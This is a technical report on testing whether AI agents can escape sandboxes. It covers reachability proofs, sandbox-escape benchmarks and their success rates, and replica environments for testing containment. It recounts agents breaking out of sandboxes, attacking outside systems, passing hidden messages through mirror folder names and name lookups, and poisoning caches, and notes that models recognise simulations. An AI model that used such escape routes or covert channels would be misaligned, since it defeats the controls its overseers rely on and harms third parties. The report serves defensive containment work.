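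The solver can catch mistakes that are hard to see in a policy's text. One policy in the paper lets anyone send messages to a queue if the messages come from a particular source. A second version adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition. Requests that give no source then pass the check, so anyone can write to the queue. A tool that only searches for suspicious wording could easily miss this.

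Zelkova answered 99 per cent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or if the policy contains something it cannot handle. A containment check should treat "unknown" as a failure, since otherwise policies too complicated for Zelkova to analyse could pass unchecked.

Later tools help teams that have not written down a limit. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the engine behind AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, which condenses a policy into short statements of who has access. Even a simple limit such as "no public access" needs a definition. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS treats a policy as public if it grants access beyond a small set of trusted accounts, networks or users. A policy can look public if every internet address counts as a separate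 member of that set, so the definition must handle address ranges separately.

### Following accounts, roles and secrets

Comparing individual policies may not reveal access that an account gains in several steps. Many identity systems have roles, which are sets of permissions that an account can take on temporarily. An account that cannot read a secret may be able to assume a role that can. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a solver-based system that includes roles in its analysis. It was built at the software company Stedi to help show that the company's own staff and accounts can never read customer data.

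The graph of the invented cluster can also include these steps. New arrows run from a machine to the account whose credentials it holds, from an account to each role it may assume, and from an account or role to each secret it may read. Suppose the mirror's account may read one of the 200 secrets, its registry password. Two years ago, an engineer also let the account assume a maintenance role for an upgrade, and nobody removed this permission. The role can read 60 other secrets.

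If an agent takes over the mirror, it can move from the sandbox to the mirror, then to the mirror's account, the maintenance role and the 60 secrets. It can read 61 secrets in total, although the account's own policy lists only one. Removing the arrow between the account and the role brings the total back to one. The path also depends on the firewall, because the agent reaches the secret store through the mirror's connection. Separate reviews of the network and the permissions could each miss part of this path.

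If one of the 60 secrets is a key to an account that can edit the firewall rules, the agent can add arrows to the graph, as OpenAI's agents did when they created public entry points. The earlier results about the network then no longer hold. A careful analysis therefore treats permission to change a rule as permission to do anything the changed rule could allow.

### What the proofs assume

In the Tiros paper, Backes and colleagues write that the tool offers assurance that "would be impossible through testing". This is a fair claim about coverage, since no tester can send every packet. But the proof assumes that the inventory is complete, that the software enforces its rules correctly, and that the deployed configuration matches the one analysed. Testing can catch some failures of these assumptions that the proof cannot.

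The calculation covers only the systems and connections in the graph, so it depends on a complete inventory. *One Click Formal Methods* (2019) calls finding a model of the system's architecture one of the key difficulties in proving that large systems are secure. A graph of Anthropic's exercises based on what the company and its partner believed would have omitted the internet connection. Engineers can find some omissions by comparing the graph with the cloud provider's list of resources and with traffic records. Probes can reveal others but cannot show that the inventory is complete.

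The analysis tool may also leave things out. AWS's Reachability Analyzer uses the Tiros model (*Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*). It shows each hop if a path is open and identifies the blocking component if it is not (AWS, *What is Reachability Analyzer?*). It does not support firewall rules based on lists of domain names (AWS, *How Reachability Analyzer works*). An engineer might well use such a list to restrict a package mirror to approved registries, and would then need another way to check that restriction.

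**Correct enforcement** is the only one of the three assumptions that can't be checked without testing the running system or examining the software's code. Fogel and colleagues state that Batfish assumes routers behave as configured and cannot detect bugs in router hardware or software. The same limit applies to checking the configuration of a mirror or an identity system, and the token-renewal flaw in OpenAI's mirror was a bug of this kind.

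The model of the software can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that most of Batfish's inaccuracies came from undocumented behaviour, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to a filter that does not exist. They now test the model by building small networks with real router software, trying unusual configurations and comparing the results with the model's.

Engineers can largely check that a network still has the configuration they analysed by downloading the current settings from every device and comparing them with the analysed version. They have to do so often, because changes outside the normal process are common in most networks, according to Brown and colleagues. Kazemian and colleagues warn that periodic snapshots can reliably detect only problems that last longer than the interval between them. With hourly snapshots, a ten-minute change has about a one-in-six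 chance of appearing in one. In networks with a central controller, a tool can check each proposed change as it arrives, as Kazemian, Chang and colleagues suggest in *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*.

Even when the files match, a device may report one set of rules and enforce another, which only test traffic can reveal. Similarly, a change to a permissions policy may not affect tokens that are already in use.

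The proof can help engineers choose which tests to run. In the invented cluster, with the mirror limited to one registry, attempts to contact an outside server from a sandbox and from the mirror should both fail. If either succeeds, at least one assumption behind the proof is false.

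## What experiments in artificial sandboxes measure

A proof about firewall rules or permissions applies to a running system only if the software enforces them. Engineers can partly test whether it does by running hostile code, or a capable AI model, inside an artificial sandbox. Some of these experiments measure what the sandbox permits, while others measure whether a model can break out or whether it will try. These measurements are easy to confuse because a model that stays inside may have been unable to leave or may have refused the task.

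### Three axes of isolation

UK AISI's three axes of isolation (tooling, host and network) help identify which part of a sandbox an experiment has tested. Anthropic's incidents, for example, were failures on the network axis.

UK AISI's toolkit consists of plugins for Inspect, its open-source program for evaluating models. The Docker plugin runs containers and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin can run more complex environments and start or stop containers on demand. The Proxmox plugin runs virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. An accompanying protocol, organised around the three axes, helps a team choose how much isolation an evaluation needs.

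### What a sandbox permits

In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) wrote 51 short Python programs to test a sandbox, instead of using a model as the attacker. Each program attempts one thing that hostile code might do. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 try to read or change files, eight try to contact outside services, and seven test for dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

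They ran the programs on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Its sandbox blocked all eight attempts at outside contact. The same eight succeeded on a research laptop, which is good evidence that the programs worked and that Dyff's sandbox had stopped them. But the programs could read Dyff's environment variables (settings a system passes to the software it runs), and some of these contained keys, so the handling of secrets needed a review.

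Rabin and colleagues replaced the riskiest actions with harmless substitutes. To find out whether code could alter a file, for example, they checked whether it had permission to do so. They acknowledge that such substitutes only indicate a risk.

The test also did not cover indirect routes to the internet. Dyff's rules allowed connections to a few internal addresses that the cluster needs, and none of the eight programs tested whether those addresses could forward traffic to the internet, as OpenAI's package mirror did.

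### Whether a model can escape

Each SandboxEval program tries one fixed action, whereas an agent can combine several and adapt when one fails. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, measured how often models escape in this way. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, uses a nested sandbox, in which a container with a planted weakness runs inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. The virtual machine holds a file with a secret string outside the container. A model that breaks out of the container can read the file but is still inside the virtual machine.

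The model gets a command line in the container. The prompt tells it to escape and where to find the file, but doesn't identify the weakness. It succeeds only if it submits the exact string. There are 18 tasks in three layers:

- orchestration (4 tasks): excessive permissions and known flaws in the software that manages containers across machines
- runtime (8 tasks): containers with too many privileges, and known flaws in the software that starts them
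- kernel (6 tasks): known kernel flaws, and poor separation between a container and the host's processes

Every weakness was already public, and the researchers checked each task with a working exploit. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. A level 1 task would take under ten minutes, and a level 5 task would take one to two hours.

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, giving each five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens here are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, not digital passes. Many attempts cost about a dollar. The researchers soon added newer models, with a limit of 100 million tokens. The table shows success rates in per cent for eight models, from the paper's full results.

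| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
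| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the overall figure for Opus 4.5 is 49 or 56 per cent.)

The easiest tasks involve configuration mistakes like those in developer tools and hastily built test set-ups. The strongest models exploited these almost every time. Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts, so the benchmark has little room left to measure stronger models.

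Part of the gap between the older and newer models may come from the token limit, which was 40 times higher for the newer ones. Across the tasks as a whole, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A model that fails with a low token limit may therefore succeed with a higher one.

### How to read the success rates

The 41 per cent for Opus 4.5 at level 3 is an average across seven tasks, three of which it solved on nearly every attempt and four of which it never solved. The average depends on which weaknesses the researchers planted, so it does not give the chance of escape from any particular container. A company whose containers have one of the first three weaknesses should expect an escape almost every time. The researchers calculate that five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 per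 cent, so a zero after so few attempts is weak evidence that the model cannot escape.

Some low scores reflect unwillingness as well as inability. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and in 92 per cent of its failures it stopped working before it ran out of tokens. It sometimes asked for proof of authorisation or declared the task impossible. A different prompt might have produced a higher score, so its score of 27 per cent is not a reliable upper limit on its ability.

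Other failures happened because the model broke its own sandbox. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts left the sandbox unresponsive, as did 47 to 65 per cent of failed attempts by the other three newer models in the table. The researchers count a crash as a failed escape, reasoning that in real use it would attract attention and end the attack. This is reasonable for a measure of escape, but it understates the damage. In some cases the whole virtual machine stopped responding, typically after an attack on the kernel, so the model had affected something outside its container. The same crash on a shared machine could interrupt other people's work. Whether it would attract attention depends on the alert route, which the benchmark does not include.

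The benchmark also tests agents one at a time. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, although GPT-5 improved little unless its token limit was low. OpenAI's agents used their message board to tell one another about such weaknesses, so a group of agents may do better than the single agents tested here.

During development, models found four escape routes that the researchers had not planned. Two used default login details in the virtual machine, and two used a kernel flaw other than the planted one. The researchers closed these routes so that each task would measure the intended weakness. But real organisations may have forgotten default logins too, so removing them made the benchmark more precise but less realistic.

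Marchand and colleagues warn that their results do not measure how likely a compromise is in a defended production environment. They planted the weaknesses themselves and ran no intrusion detection, so the agents had no need for stealth. They excluded attempts to persuade staff. They also excluded attacks on the virtual machine's boundary, so the experiment relies on the outer sandbox without testing it. Their agents were fairly simple, and better tools might raise the scores. All the weaknesses were already public, so the scores do not measure how often a model would find a previously unknown one, as OpenAI's agents did.

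### Whether a model will try

SandboxEscapeBench tells the model to escape. After its incidents, Anthropic ran experiments to find out how often models overstep a boundary without being told to. In these experiments, an automated auditor sets up an environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The internet, companies and people in it are all simulated, so a harmful action affects nobody.

One scenario is a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Anthropic recorded whether the model did anything severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31 per cent and 33 per cent.

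The newer models did better than Mythos 5 but not better than every earlier model. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, had a rate of only 22 per cent. A rate in the twenties or thirties is therefore little reassurance about how a model would behave with an open internet connection. Anthropic is cautious about the exact ranking because the results depend on how the auditor works. The auditor's efforts to draw out bad behaviour probably raise the rates, and nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face an impossible task or unclear permissions.

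A more serious problem is that the models often recognised the simulation. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it believed the infrastructure was real but assumed it was dealing with bots or actors. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly calling the environment a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, where the same models might act differently. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation in the original incident, so a model's claim that its surroundings are fake is not a reason to dismiss what it does there.

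Another scenario used programming tasks, unrelated to hacking, that a model could not finish without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 attempted to cross the boundary in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70 per cent, though its rate in the hacking exercise was only 27 per cent. A model that behaves fairly well in one scenario may therefore do badly in another.

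The last scenario imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic kept the exploits simple so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models carried out the attack. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in flawed environments, where a model could earn a high score by cheating, and that version attacked in 38 per cent of runs. The scenario can therefore detect at least some models that are willing to attack, which the production models' result alone could not show.

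Artificial tests cover only the conditions that their designers think of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It now includes all three scenarios in its testing before release.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) contains rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The company also admits in the post that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

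By default, testers should use a hardened sandbox with no internet access and only one outside connection, to the service that runs the model. The keys to that service should stay outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot steal them. Testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Nobody had done this adequately in Anthropic's exercises.

The model under test should then examine the configuration of its own sandbox for weaknesses and try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, it has no internet access, and ideally it runs inside a second sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench has a similar setup, but Marchand and colleagues planted its weaknesses to measure models, while Anthropic wants testers to use the model to find weaknesses that nobody planted. SandboxEscapeBench also gives its containers an internet connection, which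 a tester following Anthropic's rules would have to remove.

A failed escape attempt is less informative when the model gives up early, as GPT-5.2 often did. Anthropic recommends probing the sandbox at length because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs.

Testers should also confirm that every task is solvable in principle, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for ways around it. This check would not have prevented the January incident, in which the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task but failed because of a fault in the evaluation program, then tried to give up seven more times. Agents also need a working way to quit, because a task can become impossible after the check. The check also doesn't rule out tasks that are solvable but too hard for the model, which may include some of the ExploitGym tasks that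 no OpenAI model had solved.

Prompts should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment. Some evidence suggests that such wording matters. Rashidi cites an experiment in which removing the scope statement from the prompt raised the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0 to 17.1 per cent. An instruction cannot block a connection, so Anthropic also asks for a monitor that is given the limits, ends any run that exceeds them and alerts a person.

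Anthropic also scanned its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

### Which claims these experiments can support

The success rates in SandboxEscapeBench measure how often models exploit planted weaknesses, so they do not show whether a particular company's sandbox is sound. To test its own sandbox, the company can run the benchmark's 18 working exploits against an unmodified copy and check that all of them fail. For the invented cluster, this could support the claim that "on 1 October 2026, a sandbox with the current configuration resisted exploits for 18 known weaknesses". The claim would be modest, because some of the exploits target flaws that developers fixed years ago. If Mythos Preview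 also failed to escape with 100 million tokens, the company could add the model and token limit to the claim.

Because Mythos Preview eventually exploited every planted weakness, a company should, as a precaution, assume that a capable agent will find any known weakness the company leaves in place.

There is less research on the other components. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey, six are escape or adversarial benchmarks, two concern identity and credentials, and one concerns egress. None of the survey's 17 categories is devoted to pause mechanisms or to how staff respond to alerts. Rashidi also found no paper that compared isolation with access control on a shared benchmark, a comparison a company would need when choosing where to spend its effort. The search was not exhaustive, so some of the missing work may exist.

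Researchers usually test a defence against attacks they devised themselves, which may be easier to stop than real ones. One study in the survey instead collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists could be bypassed. No paper in the survey measured how often people write a faulty policy.

SandboxEscapeBench also has no shared package mirror, former employee's account or on-call engineer. Even if every escape attempt in the benchmark failed, that would not show whether an agent in the invented cluster could get out through the mirror or the old account, or whether the engineer would notice the attempts.

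## What a production-like test environment must contain

A replica can include the shared mirror and the old account that sandbox benchmarks lack, but only if its builders know that these things matter. It must copy everything that could change the test result, including services that nobody thinks of as security controls, but it doesn't have to copy the whole company. It must also stay separate from production because, as AWS's *Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* explains, an agent that runs an attack in production actually calls the tools and sends the emails that the attack specifies.

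These two aims conflict, because connecting a real service makes the replica more faithful but less separate. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes one solution, in which the security company substitutes a simulated environment whenever an agent's work involves anything production-like. This is a sensible safety rule, but it weakens the evidence for CrowdStrike's statement that none of its attacking agents has escaped, because at least some of the tests behind that statement used simulated neighbouring systems.

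### A replica that exposed a real fault

UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, where engineers try out changes before installing them in production. The copy was completely independent of production and held no real data. The engineers assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine, and they ran several AI models from that starting point.

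The models found a five-step chain that would have let one researcher reach other researchers' work and data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The findings applied equally to production, and the engineers have since fixed the fault. A synthetic test could not have exposed the fault, because nobody knew about it and could therefore not have planted it.

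Models that only read the platform's source code reported more serious flaws than models that attacked a running replica of it. But an experienced engineer found that many of the reported flaws were minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting the reports took more staff time than either of the other methods. Attacking a running replica often shows whether a flaw can be exploited, because the attack either works or fails.

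The copy had the same detection systems as production, so the exercise tested those too. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system detected repeated attempts to assume credentials and some unexpected traffic. These results don't show how quickly a person would have responded.

### Network

The replica needs the same firewalls as production, with the same version of the rules. Builders are more likely to simplify the services around the firewalls than to forget the firewalls themselves.

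A test environment needs a name server that works like the one in production. A name server turns a name such as example.org into a numerical address, and if it has no stored answer, it may query other servers on the internet. An agent that cannot open any outside connection might therefore still send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up. A replica whose name server answers only from a short fixed list lacks this route, so a test there cannot show whether production has it.

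The package mirror should be the same product and version as the one in production, with the same settings, and it should actually store and fetch files. OpenAI found that after its repairs in early July, agents passed messages by creating folders in the mirror and putting the text in the folder names. Agents could not do this in a stand-in that only hands out packages.

A replica also needs a working cache, because agents can exploit flaws in caching. On 9 July, an agent exploited a flaw in how OpenAI's mirror cached container images, the files from which a system starts new containers. The mirror fetched an image that the agents controlled and stored it under the name of a trusted one. Any workload that later requested the trusted image could have run the agents' version instead, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. To test for this kind of attack, the replica also needs an outside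 registry that the tester owns and a second workload that later requests the image.

Agents also misused the web cache that some OpenAI workloads could use to fetch web pages. On 26 May, they reached Hugging Face through it and used login tokens that other people had left in public to create a repository there. One agent then set up a small web proxy on the site to forward requests to other sites. The replica's cache should therefore pass on the same kinds of request as the real one, and the tester should try requests that change data as well as requests that read it.

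Private links connect two networks without crossing the public internet, so their traffic may never pass through a firewall at the internet's edge. OpenAI's sandboxes had such links to the web cache, and the company deleted those links on 20 July. A builder who copies only the internet connections into the test environment would miss private links.

The replica's network must also include the cloud provider's control interface, which software uses to create machines, networks and public entry points. OpenAI's agents used this interface to open parts of the company's infrastructure to the internet, and OpenAI then added controls to prevent this. A tester can check such controls only if the replica has a working interface with the same permissions as production, in a separate cloud account.

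### Identity and secrets

The replica's identity system should run the same software as production, because flaws like the one in OpenAI's token renewal are specific to a product and version. It also needs the same token lifetimes. If production tokens last 60 minutes and the replica's last five, a stolen token will seem much less useful than it would be in production. The replica should also include the services that accept the tokens, since some may keep accepting a token after the identity system revokes it.

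Roles and accounts are harder to copy because some of them are unrecorded. FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026) reports a talk by Robert Roser, head of cybersecurity at the US nuclear research laboratory. Intruders had entered through an application on the laboratory's internet-facing network. A developer had installed it with a known vulnerability and the default login details. The laboratory had no inventory of the applications on that network, so a replica built from official records would have omitted this one. Builders should therefore start from what is actually running and list every account the identity system accepts, including any that nobody remembers creating.

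Copying the real directory of accounts would put employees' names, and possibly their passwords, into a test environment. A synthetic directory avoids this by using invented accounts. The simplest way to make one is to measure the real directory and randomly generate accounts that match its statistics, such as the number of accounts, the number of roles per account, and the share that nobody has used for a year. The result looks realistic but tends to lose the exceptions that an attacker needs.

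For example, suppose the invented cluster's identity system holds 500 accounts, and only the package mirror's account may assume the maintenance role, which can read 60 secrets. A generator that gives this permission to a random account has a 1 in 500 chance of choosing the mirror's. Otherwise, the test environment loses the path from the mirror to the secrets, even though every total is still correct.

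A better method replaces each real account with an invented one and keeps every connection between accounts, groups, roles and secrets. The builder can then run the same reachability calculation on both directories. If an agent that controls the mirror can read 61 secrets in the original, it should be able to read the corresponding 61 in the copy. Randomly generated accounts are still useful for testing how the tools cope with a larger organisation.

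The test environment should use the same secret store product as production, with the same access policies, and should deliver each secret to the software that uses it in the same way. One program may read its password from a file, while another gets it from an environment variable that an agent on the same machine could also read. CrowdStrike uses a proxy that adds credentials to outgoing requests, so they never enter the agent's process. If production has a proxy like this, the test environment needs one too, or the test will overstate what an agent can steal.

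The secrets in the test environment must be synthetic. They should have the same format as real secrets and work on the replica's services, because a stolen password that doesn't work would end the attack too early. CrowdStrike keeps live secrets out of its test environments and uses only credentials that it can revoke immediately. AWS recommends replacing test credentials after each round of testing, since they can end up in logs and reports.

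### Alerts and pause mechanisms

For alerts, the replica needs the same sensors, detection rules and response settings as production. At Idaho National Laboratory, users had complained that the security tools slowed their work, and the tools had in effect been set to monitor only. According to Roser, the tools reported the intrusion but "weren't allowed to react". In a test, a fresh installation with the vendor's default settings might have blocked the intruders and falsely reassured the laboratory.

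To find out how its own staff would respond to an attack, a company needs to test with its own sensors and its own on-call engineer, with alerts from the replica travelling through the production pager. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two exercises in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked organisations at their request. At one, CISA's team took over several workstations and spread to other systems, and the security staff never flagged it. At the other, the staff caught and isolated the first attempt. A company can't tell from either result how its own staff would do.

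A test of the pause mechanism needs the production scheduler, the program that assigns workloads to machines. Many schedulers also restart workloads that stop unexpectedly. A command that kills a container might therefore appear to work in a sandbox without a scheduler but fail in production, where the scheduler starts a replacement seconds later.

OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or task. To test such a command, the environment must run several types of workload at once, so that the tester can see whether the command stops all the intended ones and leaves the others alone. Testing some cut-offs also requires physical equipment. A tester cannot check the invented cluster's power switch on a replica made entirely of virtual machines, but could do so on one spare rack with the same switch and wiring.

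### Many agents, leftover state and people who respond

A replica with all these parts can still be unrealistic if it is freshly installed, only one agent uses it, and nobody is watching. OpenAI's message board depended on many agents sharing a mirror, and their combined traffic eventually put the mirror out of service. A test with one agent would have revealed neither the message board nor the outage.

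Agents also benefit from what earlier agents leave behind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model built on another model's progress against a target, which saved time and money. In UK AISI's July 2026 incident, an agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, explaining how to reuse accounts and other material it had created. Later agents found and used them, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

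Evaluators often reset the environment after each run to make the runs comparable. A containment tester should do this for some runs, but also let a long series of agents use the same replica without a reset. AWS warns that attack material can contaminate a production agent's memory and affect how it later treats real users, so any state the test agents leave behind has to stay inside the replica.

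Testers should use the model version that will run in production, because resetting the machines does not undo the model's training. OpenAI reports that the research agents that began the second message board had been trained while the first one existed. Agents from an earlier version of the model might have behaved differently in the same replica.

The replica also needs ordinary background activity. Suppose an agent makes 30 suspicious requests in an hour. In an otherwise idle replica, they are the only requests in the log, and almost any alert rule would flag them. In production, they might be 30 among 60,000, and some of the others would look just as odd because an engineer is repairing something. Builders can imitate this background activity with scheduled backups, software installations, mistyped passwords and maintenance work at unusual hours.

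Finally, the test environment should include people. RAND argues that evaluations of hacking ability should include active defenders, who look for an intruder and change the environment in response. NATO's annual Locked Shields exercise is a large-scale example. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes a power-generation system with nearly 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines, which 16 teams must keep running during an attack. The exercise trains people and was not designed to test the containment of AI agents, but a company could use a similar format.

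US defence law applies a similar principle to weapons. It defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether a weapon is effective in the hands of typical military users. It also provides for an initial production run to supply test items that match or represent the final product. These rules stop a manufacturer from relying on a hand-built prototype operated by its own engineers. An equivalent test of containment tools would use the installed configuration and the regular on-call staff instead of the people who designed the tools.

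### What cyber ranges reproduce

UK AISI's cyber ranges are probably the best-documented attempts to build realistic networks for testing AI agents. A cyber range is a simulated network of machines and services that people or programs can attack safely. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building its own ranges because public capture-the-flag exercises were too simple and gave a poor picture of defensive monitoring. These were meant to have varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

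"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. UK AISI estimates the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that UK AISI's ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

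A harder range, Zero Energy, followed in December 2026. It has three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, automated protection on individual computers, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

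These results are impressive, but they depend on what the range left out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A security team would have many chances to notice an attack that long, but the range had no such team. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The missing protection may have helped the models, whose goal was to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Anyone who builds a replica from virtual machines could run into the same problem.

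The starting position was also wrong. An error in a router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The results are therefore better evidence about an attacker who is already inside the network than about one who has to break in. UK AISI plans to test both positions in the next version. A few probes from the starting machine before the first run might well have revealed the error.

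A more realistic network might not have been harder to attack. Zero Energy had no cloud accounts, real users or forgotten systems, all of which can give an attacker a way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the range may be more secure than many live networks. He also warned that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The range was easier to attack than a real network in some ways and harder in others, and nobody has measured which differences matter more.

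In simulated supply-chain tests published in September 2026, UK AISI examined how models behave when an attack on outside software would help them. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The institute says the main limitation is that the models may have recognised the simulation, as they often did in Anthropic's experiments. The percentages measure the models' conduct under those conditions, not whether any firewall or monitor would have stopped them.

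In these tests, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. If agents in production can ask a person for permission, a person should answer in the replica too, or the test will leave out one of the safeguards.

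Connecting a range to the real internet makes it more realistic but puts real systems at risk. In the July incident, UK AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. UK AISI now requires a justification each time an evaluation needs internet access, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. A replica usually needs only a few imitation websites and one outside server that the tester owns.

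### Which claim needs which environment

Few tests need every item in the specification. The table gives the smallest environment that could support each claim, assuming the test is sound.

| Claim | Minimum environment |
|---|---|
| A sandbox resists a list of known escape exploits | One unmodified sandbox on the production kernel and host software |
| A sandbox cannot connect directly to the internet | A replica of the sandbox network, its firewalls and its name server, plus an outside server that the tester owns |
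| An agent that controls the package mirror cannot reach the internet | The same replica, with the real mirror software, caches, private links and cloud control interface |
| Agents in separate sandboxes cannot exchange messages | At least two simultaneous workloads, all the services they share, and state that persists between runs |
| A revoked token stops working within five minutes | The production identity software and every service that accepts its tokens |
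| The mirror's account can read only one secret | The production roles, accounts and secret-store policies, with synthetic values |
| No real secret has leaked into a log or cache | Production itself, because a replica has no real secrets to leak |
| The sensors detect an agent that scans the network | The production sensors, rules and settings, with ordinary background activity |
| The on-call engineer responds within ten minutes | The production pager and the regular staff, who do not know when the test will happen |
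| One command stops every hacking evaluation | The production scheduler and stop command, with several types of workload running |
| The power switch stops the accelerators | The same physical switch and wiring, on at least one rack |

The table omits claims about what a model will choose to do because no equipment can guarantee that the model will take the test environment for a real one.

### Comparing the replica with production

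Builders can learn more about whether a replica is close enough to the original by running the same harmless probes in both and comparing the results, since they cannot tell by inspection. A probe might try to connect to a server the tester owns, look up an unusual name, request a token for a test account, or try to read a secret with no value. Each has a simple outcome, such as "connected" or "refused". OpenAI plans to use automated probers that regularly check whether its controls work as intended, and a company with such a tool could also run it on a replica.

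In an invented case, testers run 120 probes in the replica and in production: 60 for the network, 24 for identity, 16 for secrets, 12 for alerts and 8 for the pause mechanism. About half of them try something that the rules should allow. The two environments agree on 114 probes and disagree on these six:

| Probe | Replica | Production | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The package mirror contacts the tester's outside server | Refused | Connected | Nothing can be claimed about an agent that controls the mirror |
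| A sandbox looks up a name that only the tester's outside name server knows | No answer | Answered | Nothing can be claimed about data hidden in name lookups |
| A sandbox connects to an old build server | Connected | Refused | Failed escapes still count, because the replica was easier to escape from here |
| A former employee's account requests a token | Refused | Issued | Nothing can be claimed about old accounts |
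| The mirror's account reads a valueless secret through the maintenance role | Refused | Released | Nothing can be claimed about which secrets the mirror can reach |
| A program enters 20 wrong passwords in a minute | Alert | No alert | Nothing can be claimed about detecting password guessing |

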